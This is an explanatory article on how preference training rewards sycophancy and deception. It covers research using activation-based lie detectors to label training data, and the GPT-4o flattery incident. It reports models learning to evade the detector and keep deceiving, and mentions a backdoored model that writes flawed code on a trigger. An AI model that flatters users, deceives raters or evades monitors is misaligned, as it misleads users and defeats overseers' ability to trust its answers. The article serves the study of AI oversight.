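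The problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet". The chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". Users noticed flattery this crude, but a milder version would have been harder to notice and might have kept its good ratings.

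### Giving raters a lie detector

If raters can't tell which answers are deceptive, a tool might help. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. These often differ between honest and deceptive answers, so a simple statistical classifier can learn from labelled examples to tell the two apart. The classifier uses only the activations, whereas a rater has to judge how convincing the answer is.

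Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when such a detector helps label the training data. They built a set of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

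The researchers trained the detector on correct labels for 5 percent of the examples. For the rest, an expensive rater who recognizes lies reviewed the answers the detector flagged, and a cheap rater who prefers lies judged the others. The researchers simulated both raters with fixed scores.

| Answer | Score | Chance that the rater prefers it to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 | 73% |
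| Truth | 1 | – |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 | 12% |

A lie that the detector misses still earns the highest score, so this method doesn't remove the reward for deception. Cundy and Gleave found that training could still produce mostly honest models when the detector caught a large share of the lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. Training on fixed pairs of answers, rather than letting the model try out its own, also helped. With fixed pairs, models lied in fewer than 25 percent of their answers at realistic levels of detector accuracy. A model that tried out its own answers lied in 8 percent of them when the detector caught 95 percent of the lies in the data. Under other conditions, models learned to evade the detector and kept deceiving.

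The researchers recommend detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, along with a separate monitor that is not used in training. Without that monitor, a developer could mistake a model that evades the detector for an honest one.

### Larger models and false alarms

It was unclear whether the method would still work with a more capable model. Lies are easier to detect from a larger model's activations, but a larger reward model also learns more accurately which lies the raters let through. The 2025 study compared three model sizes and found no clear trend.

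Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), who work at FAR.AI with Cundy and Gleave, later tested models with 600 million to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that larger models ended up more honest when the detector was good. With a detector that caught 99 percent of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34 percent of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14 percent from the largest. Larger models were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and this seems to have outweighed the effect of their reward models, which captured the raters' weakness more accurately.

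The trend is favourable, but one in seven of the largest model's answers was still an undetected lie. The detector's 99 percent figure applies to lies in the original data, not to those the trained model produces. The researchers also ran few experiments with the largest model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version without the expensive rater, in which every flagged answer got a low score. With good detectors it worked about as well, leaving roughly 10 to 20 percent undetected lies. This version depends on having few false alarms, because each one gives an honest answer a low score.

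False alarms became common when the detector was trained on a different kind of data. The next table shows the share of honest answers that detectors flagged when set to catch 90 percent of lies, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues' summary of the research. One of the other datasets was the MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the chatbot's | 0.3% | 1.9% |
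| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | – |

At the Qwen rates, an expert would have to review around half of all honest answers, and most of the savings would disappear. Developers therefore need labelled lies from the same kind of conversation they want to oversee. There may be no one who can supply those labels for advice beyond the experts' ability.

### Wrong answers that are not lies

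The lies in these experiments always contradicted facts stated in the conversation, so a careful reader could have found them without a detector. The raters missed the lies only because the researchers had programmed them to, so the results are weak evidence about an advisor that knows more than the rater.

A lie detector may also miss wrong answers that are not lies. Wen and colleagues tested a similar detector on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger, and the detector identified the flawed programs almost perfectly. On their own models, which were trained on people's approval, the detector did little better than guessing. One plausible reason is that these models did not represent their wrong answers as wrong. In the passage task, the model had usually not seen the text it needed, so it had no right answer to conceal.

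An opponent in a debate can point out a mistake whether or not the first advisor recognizes it, which is one reason to train on judgments made after a debate instead of on simple approval. Developers can also train without raters on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and some programming. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that this kind of training is growing. It is less useful for advice on pensions or quarrels, where no program can check the answer and people's approval is still the easiest thing to measure.
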